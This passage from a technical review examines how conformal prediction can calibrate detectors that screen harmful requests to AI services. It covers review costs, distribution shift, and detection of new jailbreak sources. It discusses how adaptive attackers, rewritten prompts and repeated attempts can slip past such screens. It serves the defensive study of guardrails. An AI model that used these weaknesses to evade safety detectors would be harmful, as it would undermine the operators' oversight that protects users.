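They also show how to limit the share of flags that are false, which matters more than the false positive rate when harm is rare. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m requests and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × r/m, where r is the allowed share of false flags. It then flags the i requests with the smallest p-values. With a million requests and r = 10%, flagging 1,000 of them requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. No p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of safe calibration requests, so an operator needs at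 least 9,999 of them. The operator also needs a detector that scores harmful requests as more unusual than nearly all safe ones.

The p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average, but Fisher's combination test, which is used to check whether a whole batch contains any outliers, can fail. When the batch is large and has three times as many requests as the calibration set, the test's actual error rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

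In this theory, a flag counts as false only if the request comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. Flagging a harmless Faroese question from outside that distribution would count as a correct detection, so the procedure could meet its 10% limit even if most of the requests it flagged were harmless.

### Many kinds of harm

A request can involve both fraud and malware, so a moderation service could run a separate test for each category and calibrate each test on its own examples. The paper on face images takes a similar approach to passport-style photographs, with a test for each official criterion and separate thresholds for compliant and violating images.

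Each category needs its own examples, so the number of examples becomes a problem again. WildGuardMix has about 54 harmful test prompts per category, which is enough for a 5% miss rate but not for 1%. To deal with this shortage, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes whose scores behave similarly and gives each group one threshold. The guarantee then applies more directly to the group than to each class in it. Sharing a threshold resembles sharing a covariance matrix, which helps density estimators with small categories.

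False alarms also add up across categories. If each of 14 tests wrongly flags 5% of safe requests and the tests are independent, about 51% of safe requests get at least one flag. Dividing the error level by 14 keeps the total to at most 5%, but each test then has an error level of 0.36% and needs at least 279 calibration requests from outside its category, which are easy to find. The stricter level also makes each test rule out "no fraud" or "no malware" less often, so more requests end up with both "yes" and "no" for a category. *Max-Rank* (2023) studies more efficient corrections for running several conformal tests at once.

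According to the survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), the same method works for any division of the data by label or by feature, so the groups can be something other than categories of harm. An operator worried about missing harmful requests in Polish, for example, could calibrate on such requests alone and get a guarantee for them. It would need at least 19 of them to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

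### Limiting a loss instead of a miss rate

Coverage treats every miss alike, but missing a request for working malware is worse than missing an insult. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues present as a generalization of conformal prediction, limits the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the strictest threshold at which the average loss on the n calibration requests is at most

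α − (1 − α)/n.

For example, suppose missing a malware request is a loss of 1 and missing an insult is a loss of 0.1. With 999 harmful calibration requests and a limit of 5%, the formula allows a total loss of up to 49 on those requests. Even if the new request had the maximum loss of 1, the total over all 1,000 requests would be at most 50, an average of 5%. Since the new request is exchangeable with the others, its expected loss is also at most 5%. If every miss is a loss of 1, this gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction.

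The choice of loss matters because a total loss of 49 could come from either 49 missed malware requests or 490 missed insults. The detector could therefore meet its limit while missing nearly every insult. For requests with several kinds of harm, the loss could instead be the share of those kinds that the detector misses.

The theorem also requires that making the detector more cautious never increases the loss. A loss that adds penalties for false alarms to penalties for misses breaks this condition, because a more cautious detector misses less but raises more false alarms. *How to control LLM risks?*, a documentation page for the software library MAPIE, suggests risk control for classifiers that censor unwanted output from language models.

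### What a poor score costs

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so it can't show that a detector is good. Suppose the nonconformity scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each label. With plenty of calibration data and a 5% error level, both thresholds are about 0.95. Each label passes about 95% of the time, so coverage is about 95% for safe and harmful requests alike. But about 90% of requests get both labels, 9.5% get a single label at random, and 0.25% get neither.

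FPR@95 is a good guide to the size of the sets. At a 5% error level, the threshold for "harmful" is set so that about 95% of harmful requests get that label. If the score for "harmful" ranks requests in the same order as the detector does, the share of safe requests that also get the label is about the detector's FPR@95. Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 40% and the error level for "safe" is also 5%. About 40% of safe requests then have "harmful" in their sets, and at most about 5% lack "safe", so at least about 35% get both labels. In a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, that is about 350,000 safe requests to review. A detector with an FPR@95 of 2% would put "harmful" in the sets of only about 20,000 safe requests, with the same guarantee.

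## What do prediction sets change in content moderation?

Prediction sets let a detector leave some requests undecided, so a service needs a rule for handling those requests. The rule can matter as much as the coverage guarantee, because reviewing a large share of traffic is expensive. Researchers have tried prediction sets on toxic comments and benchmark prompts, but no study appears to have tested them on live requests to an AI assistant.

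### What to do with each set

A service can answer a request when the prediction set is {safe} and refuse it when the set is {harmful}. If a density-based detector returns an empty set, the service should send the unfamiliar request to someone who can work out what it is. If the empty set comes from a guard model's probabilities, the service should treat it like a set with both labels.

When the prediction set is {safe, harmful}, the service can answer, refuse, send the request to a reviewer or ask the user a question. Asking a question takes little effort, but it helps only if people with good and bad intentions would reply differently. If someone asks how to read the messages on their daughter's phone, the service could ask how old she is, but a controlling parent can lie. It may work better to ask whether the phone's built-in parental controls would be enough, because the service can explain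 those to a well-meaning or a controlling parent with little risk.

When there are several categories of harm, the number of labels in a prediction set is a poor guide to how the service should respond. The sets {fraud, malware} and {safe, fraud} both have two labels, but the service should refuse a request with the first set because both labels are harmful, while a request with the second may be safe and still needs a decision.

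### When should a service refuse instead of reviewing?

Suppose that reviewing a request carries a loss of 1, refusing a safe one a loss of 5 and answering a harmful one a loss of 100, and that reviewers are always right. If a request has probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 100p for answering it, 5(1 − p) for refusing it and 1 for reviewing it.

| Probability of harm | Answer | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
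|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Answer |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |

Answering has the lowest expected loss when a request's probability of harm is below 1%, and refusing has the lowest when it is above 80%. The service should therefore refuse a request above 80% instead of reviewing it, even if its prediction set contains both labels.

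That cut-off falls quickly if reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of both safe and harmful requests, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.05 × (100p + 5(1 − p)), and refusing has a lower expected loss once p exceeds about 38%. If the review itself carries a loss of more than about 4.8, perhaps because the user has to wait an hour for a reply, it is never the best option, even with perfect reviewers.

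The coverage guarantee limits how often harmful requests lack the label "harmful", but it doesn't determine p, which also depends on how common harmful requests are. In a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the earlier detector with an FPR@95 of 40% gave both labels to about 350,000 safe requests. Even if all 1,000 harmful requests also got both labels, less than 0.3% of the group would be harmful. Answering the whole group would cost at most 100,000, compared with about 351,000 for reviewing it and 1.75 million for refusing it. An operator with these costs should estimate p for each request and review only requests where p is above 1%.

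A better detector makes review more worthwhile. With an FPR@95 of 2% and an error level of 0.1% for "safe", about 19,000 safe requests get both labels. If 500 harmful requests also get both, the total loss is 50,000 for answering all of these requests, 95,000 for refusing them and 19,500 for reviewing them.

### The cost of deferring to people

Singh and colleagues studied this kind of trade-off in their benchmark, which includes no moderation data. With a separate threshold for each class, 38.3% of cases didn't get exactly one label and went to people. A more cautious version raised average coverage of the rare class from 92.2% to 97.7%, but sent 71.9% of cases to people.

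A service with a million requests a day would have to review 383,000 of them at the lower rate. A reviewer who handles 60 an hour can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so the service would need about 800 reviewers. Singh and colleagues suggest that a service with too few reviewers raise the error level until the queue is manageable, which means accepting lower coverage.

The paper reports large savings from deferring to human reviewers. When a wrong flag cost 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.5, its method cost 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a threshold rule without reviewers. But the paper's summary of results gives the threshold rule's cost as 0.340. A different review cost shouldn't explain the discrepancy, because the threshold rule doesn't use reviewers. Compared with 0.340, the saving is only about 8%.

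They also calculate that a review can be worth up to 4.35 when a miss carries a loss of 50. This figure can't be good general advice if a wrong flag carries a loss of 1, because flagging the case without a review would never lose more than 1. The calculation compares reviewing with one particular threshold rule, which may have relied on poor probability estimates.

### Toxic comments and benchmark prompts

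In an early example, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets a toxicity threshold that limits false alarms to 10% of harmless comments. The resulting detector flagged 70% of toxic comments. It missed a French insult telling someone that their speech had no effect.

In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) trained one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels for toxicity and a range for the disagreement. Moderators choose how much disagreement should trigger a review. The researchers report that training one model on both tasks improved classification, calibration and the review process compared with separate models. An operator can also see whether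 a comment needs review because the model is unsure or because people are likely to disagree.

In *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025) ran a separate conformal test for each kind of toxicity on a modified collection of Wikipedia comments. They adjusted the thresholds for rare labels and used empty prediction sets as a signal to abstain. Their sets reached the target coverage on average over all comments, but a high average can occur alongside poor coverage of rare labels, as it can with rare harmful requests.

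The closest test to request screening is in Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. They used prompts from WildGuardMix and 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier only on plainly worded prompts. It was 78.5% accurate on 8,584 plainly worded prompts and 59.1% accurate on 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past safeguards.

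In one test on the rewritten prompts, the sets averaged 2.99 labels, and 72.1% of prompts got a set containing the true label. The system requests the true label for about 5% of prompts instead of returning a set, and the researchers count these as misses. Coverage was therefore about 76% among prompts that did get a set. A coarser choice of thresholds raised overall coverage to 77.6%, but the average set grew to 5.75 of the 14 labels, too many to help a reviewer much. Average size also doesn't show how often "safe" appeared alongside a harmful category.

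These were benchmark prompts, so the results don't show how many live requests would need review. A useful live study would report how many requests received each prediction set and how many of those were harmful, since these figures determine the cost of review. Work on language models is still at an early stage. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which uses conformal methods to limit the risk of unsafe replies, states that conformal analysis has not yet been adapted to certify the safety of language models.

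### Disagreement and risk need different signals

People often disagree about what is harmful, but the usual coverage guarantee treats one label as correct. If 49% of annotators call a comment toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", and the set {not toxic} counts as a success. A detector could reach 95% coverage while giving every such comment a single label.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports how often annotators disagreed in four moderation datasets of 627 to 39,461 messages. Depending on the dataset, annotators were unanimous on 0.5% to 36% of messages, and no rating got more than half the votes on 34% to 63%. They used four- or five-point scales, so some of this disagreement was only about how bad a message was.

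Lai and colleagues use nonconformity scores to measure how far four language models' predictions are from individual annotators' labels. They don't use prediction sets to decide which messages people should review. All the models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen. The models' predictions were also further from the labels of some demographic groups of annotators than from those of others.

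*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can identify both contested comments and high-stakes decisions. The study used 142,658 comments from news sites and deliberately included extra contested ones. Each comment came with the share of annotators who had called it toxic. The main model was a cheap commercial classifier that answers several yes-or-no questions about each comment at once.

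Yadav compared two ways to choose comments for review. The first uses the model's confidence and picks comments with a toxicity probability near 0.5. The second picks comments for which many of six specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, are uncertain. For finding the quarter of comments that annotators disagreed about most, the first method had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, and the second had an AUROC of 0.750.

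The order reversed when the aim was to reduce the total penalty for errors and reviews. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.5 for a review. The penalty score, averaged over different amounts of review, was 0.504 for confidence, 0.542 for the six questions and 0.546 for choosing comments at random.

Under these costs, contested comments aren't always worth reviewing. If half the annotators call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review. If only one in six does, removing it and leaving it up each have an expected cost of about 0.83, so a review saves about 0.33. These calculations treat the share of annotators who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. Yadav acknowledges that for a contested comment, this share reflects a difference in values rather than the chance of an objectively wrong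 decision.

Choosing comments by the model's confidence did well on costs partly by accident, because the model exaggerated toxicity. When it reported a probability of 0.5, only about 24% of annotators called the comment toxic. That is close to one in six, the proportion at which review saves the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, picking comments near 0.5 did worse than choosing at random. Yadav therefore recommends correcting the probabilities first and then reviewing comments for which even the better automatic decision has a high expected cost.

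The six questions aren't a general way to find disagreement. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, their AUROC was only 0.52. They also tracked disagreement less well than the native confidence of Perspective, the specialist toxicity classifier, which already did so fairly well. An operator would have to test any such signal against annotators' disagreement on its own traffic.

Conformal calibration can correct a model's general overconfidence, but it can't separate contested comments from others with the same score. Yadav's examples include two comments that the model scored at 0.96, although 30% of annotators called one toxic and 60% the other. If the conformal score uses only the model's probability, both comments get the same set at any threshold.

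### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Prediction sets might also help the people who review difficult cases. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomized trial. In the main experiment, 450 people identified objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of names in sentences. Each person got either no help, a list of a model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as that list.

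People with conformal sets were more accurate than people in either of the other groups on all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so people with conformal sets still did worse than the model alone. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

Prediction sets may help less in content moderation. People gained most from sets with one label, but under the usual rule the service handles those cases automatically. Reviewers see the set {safe, harmful}, so they learn only that the detector couldn't rule out either label. A set of specific harm categories could be more useful because reviewers would know which policies to check.

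There doesn't appear to have been a direct replication. Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that the value of conformal sets for human decisions remains unclear, because the coverage guarantee isn't clearly connected to people's goals. A moderator, for instance, usually needs to know which mistake would be worse, and coverage doesn't measure that.

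### A middle label without a guarantee

A guard model can also use a third label for uncertain cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the service's policy. An operator can treat this content as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode.

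To create the "controversial" label, the developers split the training data in half. They trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the developers marked an example as controversial when the two models disagreed. The label therefore reflects disagreement between models, which may not match disagreement between people.

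The third label helps a service match its own policy. In a test of the 4-billion-parameter version, a model trained without the label had an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat, while the model trained with it had 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, the model without the label scored 86.1, and the model with it scored 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode.

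The reported averages overstate the advantage. The 8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt collections, but that figure takes the better mode's score on each collection. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. An operator would need labelled examples of its own traffic to choose the right mode.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label carries no coverage guarantee. Nothing limits how many harmful requests the model labels "safe", and an operator can't choose a 5% miss rate by switching modes. The operator could get such a guarantee by calibrating the model's label probabilities on harmful requests.

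Contested cases could have their own guarantee if the calibration data identified them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) labels 37,660 pairs of Chinese prompts and replies as safe, unsafe or disputed. A pair is disputed if the reply is ambiguous or annotators can't settle on an answer. A detector calibrated on requests with similar labels could include "disputed" in the prediction sets of at least 95% of disputed requests on average.

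## What remains of the coverage guarantee when requests change?

A service calibrates its detector on past harmful requests, then applies the resulting thresholds to new ones. The coverage guarantee holds fully only if the new requests resemble the old ones. Most of the guarantee survives a small change, but none of it remains for a wholly new kind of harm. Several methods can restore coverage after a change if the operator knows something about that change. Other methods monitor incoming requests for signs that the calibration data are out of date.

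### Where the proof needs exchangeability

The proof uses exchangeability once, to conclude that a new harmful request's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. With a 5% error level, the score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within the threshold.

Suppose the new request disguises its purpose in a way that no calibration request does. It fits the label "harmful" worse than they do, so its score will probably rank near the top. Its chance of getting the label could be 60% or zero, and we can't tell which from the calibration data.

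When each label has its own threshold, coverage of harmful requests is at risk only if those requests change. A change in what ordinary users ask doesn't lower it, although it may cause more false alarms.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024), which studies people who alter their inputs in response to a model, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

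Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive a bound on coverage from this distance in a few lines. Once calibration has fixed the threshold q, "the score for the true label is at most q" is an event like any other. Its probability among new requests can be lower than its probability among old ones by at most the distance D. Averaging over calibration sets gives

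coverage on new requests ≥ 1 − α − D.

A 95% coverage guarantee therefore falls to 65% when the distance is 0.3. Wholly new harm has a distance of 1, so no guarantee remains.

A distance of 0.3 arises, for example, when 30% of harmful requests are of a kind missing from the calibration set. If the detector misses all of these new requests, coverage is 0.7 × 95% = 66.5%, close to the bound. If it catches 80% of them, coverage is 90.5%. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss depends on how the detector scores the new requests.

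In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that only the change in the scores affects coverage, and this can be far smaller than the change in the inputs. Harmful requests in Faroese share almost no text with harmful requests in English, so the distance between the two is nearly 1. But if a multilingual embedding model led to similar scores for both, as it might, coverage would hardly fall.

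*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) tightens the total variation bound by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of old and new scores that lie below the same value. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound gave no guarantee, while the tighter bound gave a guarantee of 90% for large samples.

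An operator rarely knows any of these distances. Correia and Louizos consider the total variation distance impractical to estimate without the densities, so they derive a bound on the loss of coverage that needs only unlabelled new data. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the score of the unknown true label must lie between the smallest and the largest. However, their bound applies to all requests together, so if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it barely limits how low coverage of the harmful ones can be.

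### Giving recent requests more weight

Barber and colleagues also consider calibration requests collected at different times. They show that if requests are independent, the loss of coverage is at most about twice the average distance between each calibration request's distribution and the new request's distribution. An operator can reduce this average by giving recent requests more weight when computing the threshold, if it fixes the weights in advance.

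Suppose harmful requests drift slowly, so that the distance between each request's distribution and the next one's is 0.0001. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration requests, the average age is about 500 requests, and the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points. If each request instead counts for 1% less than the one after it, the average age falls to about 99 and the bound to about 2 points. However, the threshold becomes less stable, because the weighted calibration set is only as informative as about 200 equally weighted requests.

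This method suits gradual drift. The operator doesn't need to know exactly how requests are changing, only that recent ones are the best guide. If a new kind of harm appears overnight, recent requests predict it as poorly as old ones do.

### Weighting by density ratios

An operator who knows what has changed can correct for it more precisely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by

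w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

so that examples resembling the new traffic count for more. The new request also gets its own weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score because the true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration examples up to that score hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

Suppose an operator has 100 harmful calibration requests, 90 in English and 10 in Polish, but half of all harmful requests are now in Polish. Each English request gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each Polish one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, for a total of 100. A new Polish request adds another 5, or 4.8% of the new total. With a 5% error level, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the detector includes "harmful" in the prediction set unless the new request fits that label worse than every calibration request.

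The weights also reduce the information in the calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula for the effective sample size, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 10,000/278, so the 100 weighted requests provide about as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils (wing sections). They changed the mix of test cases in a known way, which reduced average coverage from about 90% to 82.2%. Weighting with the correct ratios raised it to 90.8%. An operator would have to estimate the ratios, and errors in the estimates could lower coverage again.

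The method makes two assumptions that a new kind of harm can violate. One is that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. If the input is an embedding, a wave of fraudulent requests written in everyday banking language breaks this assumption, because requests in a familiar region of the embedding space become more likely to be harmful. Total traffic in that region may hardly change, so the estimated ratio would stay near 1.

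The other assumption is that any new request could also have appeared among the old ones. If nobody could have asked about a smart lock before it went on sale, p_old is zero for questions about it, and the ratio is undefined. Giving more weight to old requests can't fix this, because none of their scores come from questions about the lock.

When the ratio is finite but very large, the method acts like a novelty detector and would flag harmless unfamiliar requests too. In the language example, a new request with a weight above about 5.3 holds more than 5% of the total weight, so its threshold is infinite and its set always includes "harmful".

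### Updating the threshold online

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't model the change at all. They adjust the error level after each prediction:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − err).

Here α is the target error level, err is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of each step. The working error level falls after a miss, which makes the sets larger, and rises slightly after a success.

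An operator could apply this to harmful requests alone, with a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, as Gibbs and Candès did. Each miss lowers the working level by 0.475 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.025 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. Eleven misses in a row would take the level from 5% to below zero. The detector would then include "harmful" in the set for every request, even safe ones, until it had recorded about nine successes.

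The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. After T predictions, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level. With the settings above, this is 191/T. To be sure of a miss rate within 1 percentage point of the target, the operator needs about 19,100 harmful requests with known labels. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that means about 19 million requests.

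Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, and the detector may miss many requests while it adapts to a new attack. Gibbs and Candès also have a result on accuracy over shorter periods, but it requires assumptions that *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice, such as knowing the size of the shift. That paper gives a method that works without them.

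The need for true labels is a bigger problem. In Gibbs and Candès's test on stock prices, each day's market data showed whether the last prediction had been right, but a detector of harmful requests gets no such feedback. If reviewers check only flagged requests, they find only the harmful requests that the detector caught. The method records each one as a success and raises the working error level, so the detector gradually becomes less cautious. To avoid this, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the requests that the detector let through, where harmful ones are very rare. The system of Skalse and colleagues tries to work with partial feedback by obtaining the true label for about 5% of prompts.

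### Sets that are valid for several sources

An operator may have calibration data from several sources, such as user reports, public jailbreak collections and its own testers, without knowing which one future requests will resemble. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, compute a separate conformal set for each source and return the union. The union contains the set for whichever source the request came from, so its coverage is at least as high as that set's. The coverage guarantee also holds for any mixture of the sources.

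If all sources use the same score, taking the union means using the loosest threshold. Suppose the thresholds for "harmful" are 0.35 for user reports, 0.42 for the testers' requests and 0.70 for the jailbreak collections. A request then gets the label "harmful" if its score is at most 0.70, so one difficult source increases false alarms for everybody. Yang and Jin lessen this problem by learning a score that suits all the sources. In tests on satellite images and medical data, their method kept its coverage for the worst source and produced much smaller sets than a plain union of separately designed sets.

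*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) also treats the test data as an unknown mixture of known sources. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) drops the mixture assumption and allows any distribution of inputs within the region where at least one source has data. Outside that region, the sources contain no information about the relation between inputs and labels. Adding sources therefore makes it less likely that a new request is unlike all of them, but gives no protection against requests that still are.

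### A measured failure

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured how much coverage a deliberate change can remove. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, not on harmful requests, and used conformal prediction to give a set of possible answers for each question. They calibrated the sets on answers that each model gave alone, then showed each model an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

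Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions stayed the same. For a predictor that averages the four models, overall coverage fell to 76%, but it fell from 87% to 47% on questions where the correct answer had only narrowly qualified for the set. When the pressure applied to a chosen 10% of questions, coverage of those questions fell by about 40 points, but overall coverage was still 86%, so an operator who monitored only the average would see little wrong.

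Weighting by density ratios changed nothing because each question was as common as before, so its weight was 1. With a separate threshold for each model, three of the four models still had coverage between 61% and 74%. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answer options. A system that acts only when the set has one answer could then act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without any pressure. This method also requires the operator to know the kind of pressure in advance.

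A request screen that reads the whole conversation could have the same weakness, because earlier messages can change the score of an identical request. The loss of coverage may be quite different in size, though. It varied widely even among these four models, and Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage with its own threshold.

### Repeated tries

Even an exact guarantee gives little protection against somebody who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the person learns nothing from the failures. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.26% per attempt. Calibrating for that rate takes at least 390 harmful requests, compared with 19 for a 5% miss rate.

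Attempts by the same person aren't independent. If the detector handles a subject well, it may catch all 20 versions of a request, so the chance that at least one gets through would be lower than 64%. But a person who sees which versions fail can adapt, which raises that chance. The coverage guarantee is for a request drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to one that somebody selected because it worked.

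Density-ratio weighting has a related limitation. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard version assumes the new distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the calibration data. People who adapt to the detector's decisions are indirectly reacting to the calibration data, because those data determine the thresholds.

If someone keeps trying to get a harmful request past a detector, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being missed, the detector will flag an average of 19 attempts before it misses one. A service that counts flags for each account can often respond well before then, even though it can't tell which later request would get through.

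### Guarantees for small alterations

Adversarially robust conformal prediction keeps its coverage when someone alters an input by a limited amount. *Can CP work on non exchangeable data*, a set of online notes, describes a version based on randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. The average changes only gradually as the input changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an alteration of length δ can raise the smoothed score, converted to the standard normal scale, by at most δ/σ.

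The method raises the threshold by the same amount. An altered harmful request then gets the label "harmful" whenever the original would have. Coverage therefore stays at 95% or more for every alteration up to length δ, no matter how someone found it. The original request still has to be exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of harm.

A coverage guarantee that allows for small changes to the input works best for images, where changing every pixel slightly can mislead a classifier without any visible effect. Small distances poorly describe how people change text. Someone can reverse the meaning of a request by replacing one word, or keep its purpose while changing every word. A limit on the number of changed words would have the same problem.

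Allowing for rewording can require a much higher threshold. The two earlier requests for a pensioner's bank code had a cosine similarity of 0.84, which is a distance of 0.57 between embeddings of length 1. Suppose the threshold for "harmful" is 0.42, the score is 1 minus the probability of harm, and σ is 0.25. Protecting against alterations of length 0.05 raises the threshold to about 0.50, but protecting against alterations of length 0.57 raises it to 0.98, so any request with a smoothed probability of harm of at least 2% gets the label. The guarantee would hold, but a great many safe requests would also be labeled "harmful".

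### Persist-3

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to detect when a service's calibration data no longer describe the attacks it receives. Its detector, Persist-3, takes a stream of attack prompts and tests whether any known source could have produced the most recent ones. A source is one jailbreak method used against one language model. Persist-3 doesn't assess whether a prompt is harmful.

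Persist-3 starts from the numbers that the language model computes internally for each prompt. It reduces them to at most 32, keeping the directions in which the known attacks vary most, and then takes five steps:

1. Compute the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from each known source.
2. Convert each distance into a p-value, using held-out prompts from that source.
3. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts.
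4. Take the smallest of these averages.
5. Raise an alarm if this smallest average reaches a threshold three times in a row.

When a prompt comes from a known source, its p-value against that source is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so −log p averages about 1. The average is usually higher against other sources. The table shows invented averages for two known sources, A and B. The threshold is 2.39, which Qian and colleagues used for short streams.

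| Last ten prompts | Average against A | Average against B | Smallest | Reaches 2.39? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | No |
| All from B | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.4 | 2.55 | 2.4 | Yes |
| All from a new source | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Yes |

Taking the smallest average matters because a stream from source A fits source B very badly. A standard combination of tests would raise an alarm as soon as the stream failed to fit one source, even though nothing new had appeared.

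The mixed stream in the table can still cause a false alarm, because neither known source fits all ten prompts. This can happen only soon after a switch, because each decision uses three overlapping windows of ten prompts, which together cover only the last 12 prompts. In one set of tests, 507 of 10,640 streams that switched between known sources caused an alarm after the switch, always within 11 prompts.

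Requiring three high averages in a row removes many isolated false alarms. The researchers could therefore use a lower threshold, and detection of new sources on short streams rose from 37.6% to 46.6%.

### How many new sources does it detect?

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 with 11 jailbreak methods and four open language models, leaving out one method at a time. They chose the thresholds using known sources only. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the left-out source halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches. It raised alarms on none of the 1,835 streams from a single known source and on 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources.

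SR-DKW, a rival detector, keeps a running total of evidence over the whole stream. The total grows when even the best-fitting source fits poorly and shrinks when that source fits well. SR-DKW did better, detecting 64.8% of the new sources, also with no alarms on single-source streams. But the uncertainty is large because there were only 11 methods. The 95% intervals are 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW.

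The advantage of forgetting old prompts is clearer when streams are longer than those used to set the threshold. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and lengthened the single-source streams from 40 prompts to 1,000. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3, and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. An operator using SR-DKW therefore has to set the threshold for the expected stream length.

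Persist-3 detected new sources much more often when they were far from every known one. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the separation from the nearest known source was 0.98. This is partly expected, because the researchers measured separation with the same −log p values that trigger the alarm. They also prove that no detector based on these p-values can distinguish a new source from a known one that produces the same p-values. Missing such a source may do little damage if the guard model handles it as well as the source it resembles, but Persist-3 doesn't check whether it does.

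The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experiments might suggest. Qian and colleagues prove that detection becomes almost certain as the window grows, provided the new source's expected average is above the threshold for every known source. Suppose there are eight known sources with 100 calibration prompts each, and the new source's expected average exceeds the threshold by 1. Their bound then guarantees 95% detection only with a window of about 66 prompts, far more than ten.

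### Adding Persist-3 to a guardrail

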